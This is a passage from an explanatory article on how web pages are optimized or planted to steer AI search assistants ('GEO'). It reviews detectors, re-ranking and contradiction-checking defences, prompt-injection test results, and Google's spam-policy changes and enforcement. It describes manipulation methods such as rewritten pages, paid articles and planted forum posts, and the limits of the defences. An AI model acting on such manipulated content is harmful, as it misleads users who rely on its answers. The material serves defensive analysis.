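Since most pages on the web are not GEO, even a low false-alarm rate produces many wrong flags. If p is the true share of GEO pages, then:

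share flagged = p × share of GEO pages caught + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate

The detector had a higher false-alarm rate in the 962-text test than in a second test on 562 texts. Solving the equation with each set of rates gives very different pictures of the same 898 flags:

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary texts | 16 of 360 (4.4%) | 3 of 281 (1.1%) |
| GEO texts caught | 92% | 89% |
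| Implied true share of GEO pages | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Correct flags among the 898 | about 470 | about 800 |
| Wrong flags among the 898 | about 430 | about 100 |

The difference comes largely from AI-written text. In the first test, 14 of the 16 false alarms were on the 120 AI-written articles. The ordinary texts in the second test all came from pages older than October 2022, so that test hardly measured this weakness. The web of 2026 has many AI-written pages, so the lower rate is probably too low.

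More AI writing could also explain part of the rise since 2024. If every page modified in 2026 were AI-written and none were GEO, the detector would still flag about 11.7% of them. That is less than 16.4%, but the estimate comes from only 120 articles, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. Only a fifth of the pages gave a usable date, and the researchers don't treat the trend as evidence that GEO is spreading.

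Results were better for professionally edited sites. The detector flagged none of 295 pages from the Cleveland Clinic, WebMD, Britain's National Health Service and a US archive of medical research. It also flagged none of 613 Wikipedia pages, but this is less impressive because its training data included Wikipedia articles as examples of ordinary text. On Amazon it flagged 11 of 54 pages.

A flag doesn't show whether a page is true. The detector may flag an honest kettle review that includes real noise measurements and miss a plainly written lie. The researchers recommend using the detector for transparency and risk analysis, not for automatic blocking. Blocking all 898 flagged pages would have removed between 100 and 430 ordinary ones, which supports their recommendation.

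The researchers also checked the sources that flagged pages cite. About 69% of 6,663 citations led to publishers with little editorial accountability or to pages they could not open. They did not check the citations on other pages, so this doesn't show that GEO pages cite worse sources.

### Demoting rewritten pages inside the agent

An AI company can also defend its agent after the search, when the agent chooses which results to read and use. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) presents GEO Defender, a defence that works at both points.

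Its first part re-ranks the search results. The researchers trained a small ranking model to put both an original page and another relevant page above the original's GEO rewrite. A further training term discourages the model from favouring one of the two honest pages over the other more than it did before. The five highest-ranked pages then go to the language model that writes the answer.

The second part is a list of advice for that language model. A program compares answers that avoided the rewritten page with answers that either used it or ignored too much honest evidence, and writes down what made the difference. The list includes warning signs and examples of honest pages that look suspicious. The list goes into the model's prompt, so the company doesn't have to retrain it.

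Li and colleagues tested the defence on lists of ten pages, one of which they had rewritten with one of seven GEO methods. These are averages over five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8:

| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of honest pages, compared with clean results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Filter for unusual text | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 47.0% | 83.3% |
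| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The warning worked best on GPT-5.5, where it lowered use of the rewritten page from 45% to 36%. But it also lowered use of honest pages from 90% to 72%, so its main effect was to make the model less likely to use any page. GEO Defender was much more selective. It also worked on four GEO methods that Li and colleagues had left out of its training, though less evenly on two of them.

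The rewritten pages that counted as attacks kept the facts of the originals, so an answer that used one was not necessarily wrong. A neutral defence would cancel the advantage of rewriting and return the page to its original position. With five places for ten pages, an average page has an even chance of reaching the model, so a rate of 6.2% suggests that GEO Defender pushes rewritten pages well below their original position. This resembles Google's early Penguin penalties more than its later policy of ignoring bad links. An honest kettle maker who hired someone to improve a product page could lose recommendations as a result.

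The experiment also provides no direct evidence about false claims. A page with an invented noise measurement in plain prose might show none of the signs the defence has learned to detect.

### Keeping the pages that agree

A different defence, *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), checks search results for contradictions. A model answers the question from each result separately, and a second model checks whether each pair of answers conflicts. The system then writes its final answer from the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.

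For example, suppose five pages list a kettle's capacity, three as 1.7 litres and two as 2.5 litres. The system keeps the first three pages and discards the other two.

Shen and colleagues proved that with enough pages this method almost certainly excludes every corrupted one, provided that no more than a fifth are corrupted and the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. In one of their tests, GPT-4o mini answered factual questions from ten pages, one of which contained a prompt injection:

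| | No attack | Attack on the top page | Attack on the tenth page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system, correct answers | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| ReliabilityRAG, correct answers | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Attacks that used false facts instead of instructions followed a similar pattern. For longer lists, the system draws small samples of pages, favouring those near the top, and compares the answers they produce. On a set of 50 pages, it still performed reasonably well when 40% were corrupted, although these were the lowest-ranked pages.

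The method suits questions with one right answer. Product advice is harder, because honest reviewers disagree about which kettle is best. With ten pages, two of them corrupted, the proof holds only if the checker finds a contradiction in fewer than one in 16 pairs of honest answers, and reviews would often exceed that rate. The checker may also find nothing that contradicts an invented durability test, because nobody else has tested the product.

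The limit of one-fifth is a more serious problem. It allows two corrupted pages out of ten, whereas the most successful attacks in the SearchGEO experiments used three. On a subject that few honest sites cover, such as a new product, the false pages could form the largest group of pages that agree, and the system would discard the honest page. Shen and colleagues rely on search engines to keep most false pages out of the results, so their defence can add to a search engine's spam filter but can't replace it.

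### What Google changed in May 2026

Google's spam policies used to define spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate Google's systems into "ranking content highly". Since May 15, 2026, the definition has instead referred to "featuring content prominently", and it includes manipulating AI responses in Google Search as an example. Schwartz prints both versions in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. PPC Land reports that the update introduced no new rules.

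Still, the new wording covers pages that shape an AI answer without ranking highly for the user's own question. Under the old definition, their owners could have argued that this wasn't spam. The penalties are the same as before. Google can lower a site's pages in its results or remove them, and it can exclude repeat offenders from features such as Top Stories. Removal also keeps pages out of Google's AI answers, because its AI features use only pages that are in its index and eligible for a snippet.

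The specific rules fit content aimed at AI systems less well, because they were written for ranking. Google forbids paid articles whose links pass on ranking credit, but a company that pays for an article to influence an AI system doesn't need a link, since the system can read the company's name in the text. The site reputation policy may not apply either, because it allows advertorials meant for a publication's own readers and exempts forums and comment sections.

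Google has rules that could apply to a false kettle review. It may demote sites that intentionally display false information about a business or service, and it reserves the right to act against kinds of spam that its policies don't list. But Google would first have to find out that the review was false.

Forum comments are even harder to police. Google counts spam posted by users as a violation but acknowledges that the site's owner is often unaware of it. Demoting a long Reddit thread because of one planted sentence would also bury the honest posts. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites Cornell Tech research on the difficulty of enforcing the policy at the source.

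### Enforcement since May

Google released four spam updates in 2026 up to early October. The June update was the first after the new wording. *Google Spam Update Rolls Out, AI Manipulation In Scope* (Southern, 2026) describes manipulation of AI answers as within that update's scope, which doesn't mean Google penalized anyone for it. *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) relays reports that the August update mainly caught mass-produced AI pages, which Google had already banned in 2024.

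On October 1 Google also told site owners that it is "critical" to check AI-generated content for accuracy by hand before publishing it. The advice covers titles, page descriptions and the hidden text that describes images. Accurate titles and descriptions matter for search agents that use them to choose which pages to open. A site that ignores this guidance has not necessarily broken a spam rule.

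The most direct evidence about AI answers comes from a study of 100 searches for business software by Lily Ray, the consultant who linked January's losses to self-ranking listicles. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when Google's AI answers cited a page on which a company ranked itself first, they left that company out of their recommendations 83% of the time.

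This suggests that Google's AI often uses such a page without repeating its main claim. But the figure needs a baseline, because if 30 products compete and an answer names five, a product chosen at random will be missing from 83% of answers. A useful test would compare how often companies appear when the answer cites their own list and when it doesn't. Rijo also notes that Ray has a commercial stake, since consultancies like hers sell help to sites that Google has penalized.

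A 38% fall in citations of self-ranking lists, the figure in Rijo's headline, would hurt the companies that publish them. It could result from a penalty, a change in how Google's AI picks sources, or companies taking the lists down. The cause matters because fear of a penalty gives a company a reason to stop, whereas a company that merely loses a citation can try another format.

### When the assistant rents its search results

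Google's policy protects answers in Google Search. It doesn't bind OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity or Microsoft, and their assistants may find pages that Google has demoted.

The other companies have also taken some steps. Microsoft's protections for Bing and its report on commercial prompt injection mainly concern hidden instructions. Signs of action against misleading content are more scattered. In one example, Claude's output warned that a set of search results was heavily spammed. Such a warning helps the user who sees it but does little to penalize the spammer.

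When an assistant's owner buys search results from another company, enforcement is split between the two companies. The search company can remove a site from its index, but it may never see the answer that a false page influenced. The assistant's owner sees the answer and any complaint about it, but can only block the site in its own assistant. The site would remain in the index and could keep misleading every other assistant that uses it.

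The penalty is also smaller, because a shop may hardly notice disappearing from one assistant, whereas disappearing from Google would lose it a large source of customers. Companies that run assistants and their suppliers could reduce this problem by sharing reports of false pages. They would then need to let site owners appeal, because a competitor could file false reports and one mistake would spread to several assistants. Google already notifies site owners of manual penalties and lets them ask for reconsideration.

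Google enforces its site reputation policy differently in Europe and the United States. If an agent runs a search from a server in Virginia for a user in Berlin, it is unclear which version of the results it should get.

### The case for disclosure

Advertising law offers another approach, which doesn't require proof that a page is false. The United States and China both require advertisements to be identifiable as advertising. The paid articles that GEOHunter traced on Chinese platforms look like ordinary reviews and news, so they are an obvious target for such a rule.

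So far, official pressure on GEO marketing in China seems to have changed the titles of that network's articles but not the network's size.

A label on the original article may not be enough, since an assistant can repeat the article's claims and leave out the label. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, therefore want the label to appear in the assistant's answer. They argue that without it, companies that hide their promotion will do better than those that buy labelled advertisements, which pushes more companies to hide their promotion.

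Wen and colleagues propose that the assistant show a label only if a source it cites or relies on carries a clear commercial signal, such as an affiliate link, the "sponsored" tag or a machine-readable statement of funding. A short note would explain that a commercial connection doesn't make the information wrong. Companies would test the wording on users and measure how often the labels were mistaken. The researchers also want regulators to treat undisclosed commercial influence in AI answers as potentially deceptive marketing.

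Wen and colleagues discuss several objections to labelling paid content. One is that any labelling system will miss some paid content and wrongly label some honest content. They reply that such errors are a reason to label only clear cases, not to leave commercial influence hidden. Another objection is that labels make people distrust information whether or not it is true, so better ranking and spam enforcement would be more useful. A third is that stronger technical defences will make disclosure unnecessary. Wen and colleagues answer that those defences look for false or malicious text, while much paid promotion is accurate.

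These replies are reasonable, but by their own argument about incentives, the proposal could discourage disclosure. The clear signals come mostly from publishers who already disclose. A kettle reviewer who marks affiliate links properly would get a label, while a paid article with no links and no tag would not. If labels reduce trust, the reviewer has a reason to remove the tag. Google's rules counter this for paid links, because an untagged link can bring a penalty, but they do nothing about paid articles without links. To detect those articles, someone would have to identify the payments or the networks of accounts, as GEOHunter's researchers did by ordering articles themselves.

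Wen and colleagues also ask for ways to challenge an answer, such as a panel that explains why the assistant chose its sources and a button that shows alternative evidence. They propose that outsiders audit assistants by questioning them repeatedly and recording which sites the assistants cite. They estimate that an audit would cost $50 to $300. A consumer group could afford to run one regularly. An audit can reveal a sudden rise in one company's mentions, but finding out whether the company paid for them takes further investigation.

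### Where honest optimization ends

Platforms differ on which content aimed at AI systems they prohibit. Google's guide for site owners advises against rewriting pages specially for AI systems, breaking them into small pieces or creating special files for AI to read, but it calls these efforts unnecessary rather than dishonest. Google is stricter about writing a separate page for every variation of a question mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers, which violates its rules.

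That rule nearly describes the GEO industry's usual method. Wen and colleagues, drawing on GEO companies' own websites and blogs, describe how the companies generate many likely questions, write material to match each one and spread it across outside platforms such as Reddit. A GEO company could reply that it is answering questions customers really ask. The same pages could then be helpful or abusive depending on their main purpose, which an outsider can only guess.

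Amazon is more open to optimization. According to *GEO-Flag*, it tells sellers that understanding how its shopping assistant interprets product information can help them write better listings. This may be one reason the detector flagged a fifth of the Amazon pages. A search engine that penalized every flagged page would punish some sellers for following Amazon's advice.

Sponsored articles are still the difficult case for news publishers. A sponsored article can inform the publication's own readers, as Google requires, and also lead an AI assistant to recommend the sponsor, so the publisher's purpose is hard to judge.

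Wen and colleagues offer a better test, based on what the publisher does to the evidence. Honest optimizers make true facts clearer, add genuine citations and help people find relevant information, while dishonest ones invent statistics and endorsements. By this standard, a manufacturer may put a kettle's measured noise level at the top of the page, in whatever format AI systems are most likely to use, but may not make up the measurement or pay for a review that appears independent.

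People can disagree about how even this test applies to self-ranking lists. A marketing agency may sincerely consider itself the best in its field, and visitors to its site can see that the agency wrote the ranking. The claim becomes misleading when an assistant repeats it as if it were an independent judgment. The assistant could avoid this by saying that the company ranked itself, without deciding whether it deserves first place.
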